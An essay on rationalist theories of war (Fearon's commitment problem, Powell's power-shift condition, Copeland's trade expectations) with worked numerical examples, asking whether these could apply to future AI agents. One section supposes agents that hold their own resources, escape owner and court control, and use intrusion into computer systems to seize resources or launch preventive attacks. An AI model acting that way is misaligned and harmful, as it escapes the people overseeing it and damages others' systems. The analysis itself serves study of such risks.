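# Trade expectations, shifting power and preventive attack among fast-improving AI agents

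## Why agents that profit from trade might still fight

Two parties are economically interdependent when each would lose something valuable if they stopped trading. *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (Gartzke, 2017) traces the argument that commerce discourages war back to Montesquieu and Adam Smith. More recently, two political scientists have described conditions under which trading partners may still fight. James Fearon showed how a shift in power can leave two states unable to rely on any peace they might sign, which is known as the commitment problem. Dale Copeland argued that a state's expectations about future trade matter more than its current trade.

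Both men wrote about states, but their arguments rest on fairly abstract conditions: the parties have conflicting aims and changing strength, and nobody above them can enforce a deal. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, could come to meet these conditions too. If such agents traded while some improved much faster than others, the trade might make them safer, or it might give one of them a reason to attack.

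### The puzzle of costly fighting

War brings losses to everyone who fights it, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, takes this as the central puzzle. If two states fight and end up with some division of territory, both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep the soldiers and money they lost. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to show what stopped them from finding a deal that avoided these losses, as well as what each side had to gain by fighting.

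Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A has a 40 per cent chance of winning and B has a 60 per cent chance. The winner takes the whole prize, but fighting destroys 20 per cent of it, leaving 0.8. On average, A can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from a fight, and B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A will therefore refuse any share below 0.32, and B will refuse any share below 0.48, so A can get at most 0.52 by agreement. Any division that gives A between 0.32 and 0.52 leaves both better off than fighting.

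Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 0.20, equals the amount that a fight would have destroyed. This amount is the bargaining surplus, or what remains to share once each side has what it could secure by fighting. The surplus equals the amount destroyed whatever the numbers are. Let p be A's chance of winning and d the share of the prize that fighting destroys. A's minimum is p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which leaves a surplus of d.

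Fearon's own version subtracts a separate cost from each side's expected winnings, which gives a range from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Costs of 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B reproduce the figures above. His costs cover slightly more than damage, because he measures them relative to how much each state cares about the stakes. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects to suffer much.

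The parties don't have to be evenly matched for this to work. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, notes that even a party certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were sure to win, it would still collect only 0.8 by fighting, so B might keep as much as 0.2 in a peaceful settlement. The present division doesn't have to satisfy everyone either. Suppose A now holds 0.7 of the prize and B holds 0.3. B could expect 0.48 from a fight, so its threat to attack is believable. But A would rather give up enough to satisfy B than fight for an expected 0.32, so they change the division without fighting.

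Fearon makes three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. The parties must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. And the prize must be divisible. The last assumption seems the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be split. Fearon replies that money and linked concessions can make most disputes divisible, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that the parties can use a lottery for the rest. Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery.

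Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational parties still go to war. One is that a party has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B still puts A's chance of winning at 40 per cent, while A, knowing something about its own forces that B does not, puts it at 70. A now demands at least 0.56, B will concede at most 0.52, and no division satisfies both. A could tell B what it knows, but B would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

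The other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to fighting but one of them would have reason to break it later. Slantchev adds that peace may be expensive too, a possibility the simple model leaves out. If each side must keep paying for an army to guard the agreed division, a single war can look cheaper than decades of armed peace.

### What trade adds

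Liberal theorists hold that trade makes war less likely because fighting usually interrupts commerce, so either side would lose the gains from trade by attacking. Suppose that in the example above peaceful trade is worth an extra 0.05 to each side. A would then settle for 0.27 of the prize, and B would let A have up to 0.57, which widens the bargaining range from 0.20 to 0.30. In a discussion of Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Fordham adds that the relevant quantity was always the value of future trade, and that scholars often use current trade as a proxy because they can measure it.

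Realists, who hold that states care above all about their security, see trade as a source of vulnerability. A country that imports its oil, for example, gives its supplier a way to put pressure on it. How vulnerable the country is depends on what it would lose if the trade ended, including both the gains from trade and the cost of adjusting. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) describes interdependence in this view as a risk factor for war, with military power as the main remedy. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) summarises the realist argument that states may try to escape dependence by seizing the resources and markets they need.

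Both claims are plausible, and Snyder finds considerable evidence for each, but neither predicts when fighting would start. The liberal claim can't fully explain peace, because the example has a bargaining range even before trade widens it. Trade does help with modest misjudgements. If A overrates its chances at 70 per cent, trade worth 0.05 to each side lowers A's demand from 0.56 to 0.51 and raises B's limit to 0.57, so they can agree. If A puts its chances at 80 per cent, it demands 0.59 even with trade, which is more than B will accept. Whether trade is enough depends on the size of the other obstacle, which the liberal claim doesn't cover.

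Gartzke argues that major wars are so expensive that losing one partner's trade rarely adds much to the total. By his count, fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of states since the Second World War have traded enough for the loss to make a large difference. He also notes that raising the cost of war can turn a dispute into the game of chicken, where each side would rather yield than fight, but would most like the other to yield. Each side can then use a valuable trading relationship to threaten the other. Scholars may also credit trade with some peace it didn't cause, because states that expect to fight avoid trading with each other.

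The realist claim has a different gap. It doesn't explain why a dependent state goes to war when it does, since dependence tends to last. A state may import most of its oil for thirty years and go to war in only one of them. A dependent state that attacks a willing supplier also usually loses the trade it needs. Something has to change before attacking looks better than buying. Copeland points to expectations of future trade, and Fearon to the balance of power.

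### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Pre-emptive and preventive attacks are easy to confuse. A party attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively when it expects to be in a worse position later, even if nobody is threatening it now. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that pre-emptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

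The order of events does not reliably show why a state went to war. In Levy's example, Germany's leaders in 1914 wanted war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame. Levy uses "preventive" only for military responses to a loss of relative military power. A wider use also covers a party that attacks because it expects to lose its trade. The two meanings overlap in practice, since a state that loses its imports may grow weaker as well as poorer.

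Pre-emption depends on an advantage in moving first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers without a sheriff: each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the numerical example, suppose A wins 55 per cent of the time if it strikes first and only 25 per cent if B does. A now needs at least 0.44 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.60. Those shares add up to 1.04, so no division of the prize can give both enough. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because the loser may not survive to retaliate.

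Fearon doubts that this pure case explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse. He thinks preventive motives are more common and more important. They can arise without any advantage from surprise, if one side expects its odds of winning or its access to supplies to be bad enough next year.

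The attacker's aim also matters. In Levy's account, the purpose of a preventive war is to degrade the rival's capabilities, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The attacker has no use for the target and is willing to destroy it. In a preventive seizure, the attacker aims to take supplies it depends on. The standard example is Japan's decision for war in 1941, when its leaders feared losing access to resources they badly needed.

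Trade affects these two aims differently. A party that wants to destroy its rival would lose whatever it buys from that rival, so trade gives it a reason not to attack. A party that wants to seize its rival's goods hopes to keep getting them without paying, and it will hold back mainly if the goods would not survive the seizure. Oil wells often would survive, but skilled work often would not. Gartzke observes that nobody can effectively force workers in knowledge industries to be creative, which makes conquering them a poor investment.

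### When AI agents would resemble states

For any of this to apply to AI agents, several conditions must hold at once, one of which is that their goals conflict. Two agents working toward the same outcome have nothing to divide, even if one is much stronger. Goals can conflict without hostility, for example if both agents want the same limited supply of computing hardware for different tasks.

The agents must also have their own resources, such as money, hardware or data, that they can trade and lose. An agent that spends its employer's budget is roughly like a purchasing clerk, in that the gains from its trades go to someone else.

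Fighting also requires some way of taking things without consent. States use armed force, but software would more likely use intrusion, which means breaking into a computer system to copy what is on it or take control of it. Without this option, the most an aggrieved agent could do is refuse to trade. Intrusion may also destroy little of the prize, since copying a file leaves it intact, whereas an army damages the province it conquers. If fighting destroyed only 2 per cent of the prize, the bargaining range in the example would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02, and quite small misjudgements could eliminate it.

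The final condition is that nobody reliably enforces the agents' agreements. Fearon defines anarchy among states as the absence of an authority that can police agreements. Under anarchy nothing stops a state from using force, he argues, but that doesn't explain why it would choose a destructive fight over a deal. Anarchy matters when both sides want a bargain that would hold only if someone else enforced it. Likewise, the lack of an enforcer would not by itself make AI agents fight, but a reliable one would remove most of the commitment problem, even between agents of very unequal strength.

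These conditions come in degrees, and at present AI agents mostly don't meet them. People and firms own the agents, pay for the hardware and supervise the work, though not always closely. If two companies' purchasing agents disagree about a contract, the dispute belongs to the companies, and a court can settle it. If two rival governments use AI agents against each other, the theories apply to the governments as usual, with AI as one more source of their power. War and trade among the agents themselves is therefore mostly a question about a possible future in which some agents hold their own resources and no owner, court or government can reliably make them keep a bargain.

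## How a shift in power can rule out a peaceful bargain

Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta, and historians have explained many later wars in the same way. Fearon thinks the usual form of this argument leaves out a step. A rising state has good reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make enough concessions, now and later, for its declining rival to prefer peace. Uneven growth alone therefore doesn't explain war. In Fearon's account, the two states fight because the concessions that matter would come later, and the rising state can't commit itself to making them.

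Suppose A and B from the earlier example divide a new prize worth 1 in every period, instead of a single prize. A is the rising side, with a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now and an 80 per cent chance from the next period on. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in every period from then on, less the 20 per cent that fighting destroys.

If they fight now, B can expect 0.48 per period and A can expect 0.32, so both would do better with a permanent contract that gave each of them half. But once A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.64 per period from a war, and it will not leave B more than 0.36. B can foresee that A would not keep a promise of half the prize, so it may do better to attack while it still has the advantage.

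In this account, each side understands the other perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid a war, and neither side's aims change. Fearon contrasts this with the usual picture, in which states distrust each other because they can't read each other's intentions. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Whatever Saddam Hussein meant to do next, one could predict that less competition among oil sellers would raise prices.

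### Powell's condition

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general account of how large a shift in power must be before no deal can work. Powell considers two parties who divide a stream of benefits and can't commit themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in an expected share of the stream, but doing so destroys part of it. The amount each can lock in changes over time. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars.

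To compare present and future gains, a party weights the next period relative to this one by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A prize of 1 in every period is then worth V = 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 when δ is 0.9.

Start with what B, the declining side, can secure by fighting now. It wins with probability 1 − p and keeps a fraction 1 − d of the stream, so its expected payoff is

M<sub>B</sub> = (1 − p)(1 − d)V = 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8.

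Next comes the most that A can credibly offer to prevent this. In the current period A can give up the entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, it can promise B only what remains after A has taken what it could then get by fighting. Any larger promise would mean that A had agreed to accept less than a war would bring it, and B would not believe that. If M<sub>A</sub>′ stands for A's payoff from fighting next period, A's best credible offer is

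1 + δ(V − M<sub>A</sub>′).

If A's chance is 80 per cent, M<sub>A</sub>′ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4. A's best offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to B, less than the 4.8 B can expect from a war. B therefore attacks, even though A has offered it everything today and everything A can credibly promise for later.

Powell rearranges this comparison to show what drives it. Let M<sub>A</sub> be what A could secure by fighting now, which is 3.2 here. B prefers war whenever

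δM<sub>A</sub>′ − M<sub>A</sub> > V − (M<sub>A</sub> + M<sub>B</sub>).

The left side measures how much A's power grows from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. When the shift in a period exceeds the surplus, no believable division can satisfy both parties. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 6.4 − 3.2 = 2.56, which exceeds the surplus of 10 − 8 = 2.

Putting the probabilities back in gives a condition on Δ, the rise in A's chance of winning:

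(1 − d)[1 − p + δ(p + Δ)] > 1.

With p = 0.4, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, this condition holds when Δ is above about 0.32. If A's chance rose only to 60 per cent, A could credibly offer B 5.68, and the two could keep the peace. If the parties care almost as much about the next period as about this one, the condition approaches Δ(1 − d) > d, and the threshold in the example falls to 0.25. B then fights if it gains more by fighting now instead of later than the fighting destroys.

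The cost of conflict has a large effect on these thresholds, as the following figures for p = 0.4 show.

| Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Smallest shift that rules out peace, δ = 0.9 | The same for very patient parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | none | none |

The last row has no threshold because A starts at 40 per cent and can't gain more than 60 points. If fighting destroys 40 per cent of the prize, B would rather accept a total loss of power than fight. If fighting destroys only 2 per cent, a seven-point gain for A is enough to cause a war.

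Patience makes a peaceful bargain harder to sustain in Powell's setting, although in many repeated games it makes cooperation easier because patient players have more to lose from retaliation. A patient declining side puts more weight on the years of weakness ahead, so one period of generous treatment does less to make up for them. With the numbers above and d at 0.2, B would never attack if its discount factor were below 0.65, however fast A grew.

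The threshold of 0.32 is also rather favourable to peace, since it assumes that B will later receive everything above A's minimum, as it would if it made all the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the offers and leaves the other side only what it would get from a war. If A made the offers in the example, B would attack at any shift above about 0.07. For shifts between 0.07 and 0.32, peace therefore depends on which side has more bargaining power.

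In that middle range B has a commitment problem of its own, which Fearon also points out. Suppose A's chance will rise to 60 per cent. If A makes all the offers, B can expect only 0.32 per period after the rise, so it prefers to fight now. B would have no need to attack now if it could bind itself to fight later over any share below 0.43. A could get only 0.48 by fighting, so it would accept 0.57 and leave B 0.43. But A knows that after the rise B would rather take 0.32 than fight, so B's threat would not be credible.

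### Fear of a bad peace

In the example, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, when B would lose most of the prize without a fight. Fearon gives the declining side this motive, and Slantchev makes the same point in his textbook. A has no plan to attack later, because once its chance of winning has risen to 80 per cent, it can get at least as much from an agreement as from a war.

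The Gulf War of 1991 fits this description. Fearon notes that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. On this reading, the United States fought to avoid years of bad terms.

He reads the fears of German and Austrian leaders in 1914 similarly. A stronger Russia might never have attacked them, since war would still have harmed Russia. But it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders feared that this would break up their multi-ethnic empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was hardly worth proposing, because Austria would have had no choice but to give way to a stronger Russia.

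It is less clear how much of the war this explains. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, and concludes that the fear of Russian growth probably made war more likely in combination with other causes, such as private information. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which suggests that they were more willing to risk a general war than determined to have one.

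In a real crisis it can be hard to tell whether two parties are fighting because they disagree about their strength or because of a commitment problem. Learning the truth should help them settle in the first case, but under a commitment problem they may agree about everything and still fight. Powell thinks this describes Britain's path to war in 1939. During the 1930s British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain about his aims and less willing to accommodate them. A few days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

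Long wars pose the same difficulty for explanations based on private information. Powell reports that 70 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve quite well, so something else must be keeping them from settling. One plausible reason is that they can't trust a settlement. The durations alone don't establish this, because wars can also last when some of the people running them profit from them.

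### Where else the same problem appears

Powell argues that surprise attack is also a problem of shifting power. A party that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. In the earlier example, A won 55 per cent of the time if it struck first and 25 per cent if B did, a difference of 30 points. Multiplying 0.30 by the 0.8 that survives fighting gives 0.24, which exceeds the 0.20 that fighting destroys. This is the same condition as for patient parties, with the first-strike advantage in place of Δ.

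Powell treats indivisible prizes similarly. Both sides would do better with the lottery Fearon suggested than with a war at the same odds, but the loser of the lottery could still go to war. He compares this to two firms that would rather use an arbitrator than go to court, which works only if the arbitrator's decision is binding.

The damaging shift in power may also happen inside one of the parties. In the single-prize example, A needed at least 0.32 and B would give up at most 0.52. Suppose a faction governs A and has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace, but a 90 per cent chance if A fights and wins. Whichever faction holds power must give the other a tenth of A's resources. The governing faction now prefers peace only if A gets at least 0.525, slightly more than B will concede. War would leave the country as a whole worse off, but the opposition cannot credibly promise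 to look after its rivals once it takes office.

Powell distinguishes this from a simpler motive for war, the expense of armed peace that Slantchev described. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that it would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about its expense, which can burden a state even if its power isn't falling.

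### Slow growth

Gradual shifts in power can be as dangerous as sudden ones. Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift from one period to the next, but the length of a period is a modelling choice. If each period in the example is a year, A's chance doubles from 40 to 80 per cent within a year and B attacks. If each period is a month instead, A gains a little over three points per period, and no single month's shift comes near the threshold. But B still faces the same loss by the end of the year, and the most A can offer is still the whole prize until then and 0.36 of it afterwards, so B should attack in this case too.

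Krainin (2015) addresses this gap by studying shifts in power that continue over many periods. He finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause a preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. This connects the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older body of work on how long-term changes in the ranking of states lead to war.

Slow growth can add up to a shift that rules out peace. Suppose A's chance of winning a war starts at 40 per cent and rises by two points per period, and both parties are very patient (δ = 0.99). After twenty periods, A's chance will be 80 per cent. Even if A handed over the whole prize in every period until then, the discounted total would be worth less to B than a war today, so peace can't last through all twenty periods. If δ is 0.9, however, the same growth never causes a war, because B hardly cares about losses so far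 away.

A delay before war has a similar explanation. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and A's jump from 40 to 80 per cent is still three periods away. A can now make B an acceptable offer, because B will receive generous shares for a while and will still be strong enough to attack afterwards. In the last period before the jump, A can no longer make a believable offer that B would accept. An observer who looked for a change in power just before the war would find none, because the change that caused it had not happened yet.

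This makes the theory more realistic, but also harder to test. If a war can follow a slow shift after a long wait, a historian can find a suitable shift before almost any war. Testing the theory therefore requires independent evidence of what the declining side expected and how far ahead its leaders were looking.

### Growth that a party chooses

So far A has grown as a country might through a rising population or a booming economy. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments that a state decides to make. This changes the result a good deal, because A has a reason not to invest if B can see the investment and would attack in response.

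Suppose that the two sides in the example normally split the surplus equally. Without a weapons programme, A gets 0.42 per period, worth 4.2 in total. If A starts a visible programme that would raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent, B attacks at once and A can expect only 3.2, less whatever it spent on the programme. A therefore does not start one. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters investment that would shift power.

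Secrecy removes this protection. A may hope to finish the programme before B notices, when it is too late for B to stop it. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. With the same equal split, B can expect 5.8 from continued peace if A has no programme, but only 2.92 if A has one that B fails to stop. War now is worth 4.8 to B. B should therefore attack once it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above about 35 per cent, which means it may attack even when A probably has no programme.

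Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War of 2003. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog commentary on their article, draws the broad conclusion that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. It also suggests that the argument should calm fears of an American preventive war against China, since acquiring nuclear weapons is one of the easiest ways to produce a sudden and massive shift in power, and China acquired its own decades ago.

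The broad conclusion seems too strong. Uncertainty explains why the threat of attack fails to deter, but B would have no reason to fear a hidden programme if a stronger A could bind itself to keep the old terms, so the explanation needs both uncertainty and A's inability to commit. The argument also depends on growth that a party could stop without serious harm to itself, for example by closing a weapons plant. A government can't easily halt its whole economy because a neighbour finds it alarming, and few governments would believe another that claimed to have done so. The commitment problem therefore remains when the shift in power comes from general economic growth.

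Uncertainty about motives can help keep the peace. In the bargaining models, both sides know that their goals conflict, whereas *Hedging for Better Bets* models a case in which they aren't sure. The declining state can adopt limited containment, restricting the rising state by measures short of war. This reduces what a hostile rising state would gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be strong enough to prevent an attack even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

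### When the prize is itself a source of power

States often have disputes over things that would help them win later disputes. Territory is the usual example, since it may contain a mountain pass or the factories that supply an army. AI agents might have such disputes over computing hardware. Conceding something of this kind makes the other side stronger, and it can then demand more.

Fearon thinks this may have contributed to the Winter War between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad in case of a European war. The Finns cared little about the islands, but they had just seen what Stalin did in the Baltic states and doubted that he would stop at the islands once he had a stronger position.

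A dispute over territory that strengthens its holder need not end in war, even though each concession can lead to another. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, reached this result, which Powell describes in detail, using a model in which one side proposes a division of territory in every round and the other accepts it or goes to war. The proposer's chance of winning depends on how much territory it already holds. If that chance rises smoothly with territory, so that a small concession brings only a small gain in strength, the two sides never fight.

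The two sides avoid war because, in each round, the proposer demands just enough to leave the other side indifferent between giving way and fighting. Suppose that the proposer starts with 40 per cent of the territory, that its chance of winning a war always equals its share, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. Suppose also that a war would cost the other side as much as the whole territory yields in two rounds. The proposer then takes two more percentage points in each round. After twenty rounds it holds 80 per cent, and the other side no longer has anything to gain by fighting. The proposer takes the rest in the next round, so the model predicts peace in this case even though the weaker side loses everything.

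The result changes when strength increases in large jumps rather than gradually. If holding a ridge or river crossing would sharply raise the proposer's chance of winning, the proposer can't take only a small part of that advantage. The other side must accept the whole jump or fight now, and it fights if both sides are patient enough. Even if the ridge would satisfy the proposer today, conceding it wouldn't settle the dispute, because the proposer would then be strong enough to demand more.

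Fearon and Powell differ over how large a jump in power must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, any jump can cause war if the parties are sufficiently patient. Powell attributes this to the model's treatment of the loss from war as a fixed amount, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits when the parties hardly discount the future. He assumes instead that fighting destroys a fixed share, d, of the stream. The jump must then be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee war, or 25 percentage points when fighting destroys a fifth of the stream. Powell considers jumps of that size less plausible for ordinary rivers and mountain ranges.

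The choice between the two assumptions depends on whether the damage from fighting lasts. Temporary damage, such as burned fields that grow back, looks more like Fearon's fixed sum. If a war permanently ruins part of what the winner takes, Powell's version fits better and small jumps in power are less dangerous.

The same link between possessions and power can also favour peace. A rising state that can hand over some of the sources of its new strength may have reason to do so, because a smaller advantage gives its rival less reason to attack. Fearon interprets a custom of classical European politics in this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let the other powers make compensating gains, and sometimes it did.

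## Copeland's theory that expected trade matters more than present trade

In the bargaining models, a state may attack because it expects to grow weaker. Dale Copeland studies states that expect this because they think others will stop trading with them. *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland 1996) begins with two periods that neither the liberal nor the realist view explains well. The European powers traded heavily with each other before the First World War but still fought, which is hard for liberals to explain. Realists can call that trade a cause of the war, but it had already been high for thirty years. Germany and Japan relied on foreign raw materials when they turned to war in the late 1930s, but they had relied on them even more in the peaceful 1920s.

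Copeland concludes that leaders' beliefs about future trade must matter as well as the present level of trade. He developed the argument in a 2015 book, also called *Economic Interdependence and War*.

### Gains from trade and the cost of a cut-off

In Copeland's example, a state produces 100 units a year without foreign trade, and open trade with a partner would raise this to 110. To reach 110, the state has to specialise, perhaps by building factories that run on imported oil. If the partner then stopped trading, output would fall to 85. The state would lose the 10 units it had gained and a further 15, because its specialised economy would be less productive without trade than its old one. Copeland adds these losses and puts the state's dependence at 25.

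He thinks each of the older theories covers only part of this. Liberals usually count the 10, while realists concentrate on the 15. He criticises Richard Rosecrance, a prominent liberal writer on trade, for treating reliance on foreign energy much like reliance on foreign fashions, as if a cut-off would only reduce consumer choice. Access to other suppliers can make a state less dependent, but a partner that can mount a blockade may leave it with no alternatives.

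Dependence measures how much a state could lose, but not how likely the loss is. Let q be the chance that trade stays open. Compared with never having traded, the expected value of trade is

10q − 15(1 − q) = 25q − 15.

At q = 0.9 this comes to 7.5, and at q = 0.2 it comes to −10. The state compares this figure with what it expects from war. Suppose a war would leave it 8 units worse off on average. It would still prefer war if q fell below 0.28, because it would then expect to lose more than 8 units from peace. Copeland describes war in such cases as the lesser of two evils.

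The formula does not include the current amount of trade. A state that trades heavily may attach a negative value to trade because it expects its partner to cut it off. Expecting trade to open up may also lead a state to value peace even though it hardly trades now. Copeland argues that this is why the Cold War eased in the early 1970s and late 1980s, when Soviet trade with the West was still low but Soviet leaders needed Western technology and expected to get more of it.

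The theory is most useful for states of roughly equal strength. A large state may profit from conquering a small one no matter how good its trade prospects are, so a war between them would be weak evidence about the effect of trade.

### The four combinations

A less dependent state has less reason to care about the future of trade. If trade adds only 2 units and a cut-off would take away only 3, the formula becomes 5q − 3. This state would never choose a war in which it would lose 8 units, because even a certain cut-off would take away only 3. The table compares these results with the liberal and realist predictions as Copeland describes them.

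| Dependence | Expected trade | Liberal view | Realist view | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Good | War less likely | War more likely | War least likely |
| High | Bad | War less likely | War more likely | War most likely |
| Low | Good | Less restraint on war | No effect | Little effect |
| Low | Bad | Less restraint on war | No effect | Little effect |

The theories differ most clearly over states that depend heavily on trade. In Copeland's account, such a state can go from the safest position to the most dangerous without any change in its current trade, if its leaders come to expect a cut-off. When dependence is low, whether there is war or peace depends on other causes.

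A state can trade little and still depend heavily on others, for example when it needs foreign oil but can't buy much of it. Copeland says Germany and Japan were in this position before the Second World War.

### Where expectations come from

A state's trade prospects depend mainly on whether its partner will be willing and able to keep trading. The 2015 book lists six things that can change this, though Morelli and Sonno stress that the list is incomplete. *贸易预期与大国冲突前景* (胡 2021), a review by Hu Ran of Peking University, explains how the six fit into the theory.

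Two of them arise inside the trading partner. It may use up its own raw materials and start competing for supplies elsewhere, or its legislature may block what its government has agreed. Copeland's example of the second is the American promise of more trade with the Soviet Union. In 1972 Soviet leaders thought President Nixon could deliver it. Two years later, after Watergate had strengthened Congress, they could no longer expect it on terms they considered reasonable.

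Three more reasons involve third countries, and any of them can lead the partner to restrict trade even if it has no quarrel with the dependent state over the trade itself. The partner may suspect that the dependent state has designs on another great power. It may also have to intervene in a small country, either because of unrest there or because a rival great power is moving in.

The remaining item, the partner's fear of the dependent state's growth, connects the theory to the power shifts of the previous section. Copeland expects the more dependent state to gain more from trade, so it is often the rising side. Its partner, the declining side, may cut off trade to slow it down. If that works, the two switch roles, and the state that was rising now has a reason for preventive attack.

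The dependent state can influence its trade prospects by offering concessions, and Copeland grants that some concession would always be enough. But the concession required may be too great. In his extreme example, the partner demands that the state disarm and let a foreign army occupy it. If the partner won't reduce such a demand, the state has to treat its poor trade prospects as given.

### The spiral between insecurity and restriction

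Each side's precautions can also bring about what the other fears. Suppose a state worries about its oil supply and sends warships to guard the route. Its partner takes this as preparation for aggression and limits oil sales. The state now has more reason to worry, so it seizes a port near the wells, and the partner limits sales further. In the 2015 book, Copeland calls the underlying problem the trade-security dilemma. He modelled it on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive weapons frighten its neighbours into arming. The partner can also start the spiral if it expects a war and cuts trade to avoid strengthening a future enemy.

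Both sides have a reason to be careful if they can foresee such a spiral. The dependent state can behave moderately to keep its supplies, and its partner can keep trading to build a reputation for reliability. In his reply to the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, Copeland uses this mutual caution to explain why the United States and China kept increasing their trade after 1985. He criticises offensive realists for holding that states must assume the worst about each other. If states did so, a spiral could not increase their mistrust, because it would already be at its maximum.

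### *A World Safe for Commerce*

Copeland's 2024 book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, applies the theory to American foreign policy from the Revolutionary War to the present rivalry with China. Nathaniel Smith, who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, describes a model that divides the world into three realms: the allies a great power trades with, the neutral states it trades with, and its rival's main trading and military partners. The power's behaviour depends on its drive to enlarge its own realm at the rival's expense, how much it relies on trade with the other two, and above all how it expects that trade to develop.

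Copeland's 2024 model partly answers two earlier objections from Richard Maass, one of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues. Maass objected that the theory described trade between two states, while most of Copeland's cases involved great powers competing over some other region. The 2024 model includes these contested regions. Maass also doubted that one could separate a state's fear of decline from its wish to grow. The model assumes that every great power wants to expand its economic reach.

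The new book also pays more attention to the rival's character. A state judges whether its rival is rational and whether it seeks security or something else, such as glory. If the rival seems to be becoming less rational or more interested in glory, the state expects less trade and adopts a harder policy, which can start a spiral. According to the Independent Institute review, Copeland concludes that the United States should not worsen the trade prospects of an adversary in economic decline. He also argues that China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment need not be aggressive, since any great power would seek influence in neutral countries.

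### Objections to the logic

Fordham objects that liberals were always concerned with future trade. Gartzke's point that an opportunity cost can affect a decision only if it lies in the future supports this objection. Copeland replies that liberals leave out the cost of adjustment. They also tend to assume that profitable trade will continue, which makes present trade look like a good guide to the future. The reply is fair, though a liberal could simply add the 15 units to the cost of fighting. The prediction changes when the state expects trade to be cut off, because it would then lose the 15 units even if it stayed at peace, and they would no longer discourage an attack.

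Another contributor to Gartzke's symposium finds it unclear whether Copeland means to extend, combine or replace the older theories. The contributor also asks how anyone could test a theory that both competes with realism and is fundamentally realist. Copeland had already told the roundtable reviewers that such labels matter little if the causal claims are distinct. He considers his theory realist because the leaders in it care about their state's security and not about the welfare of its traders.

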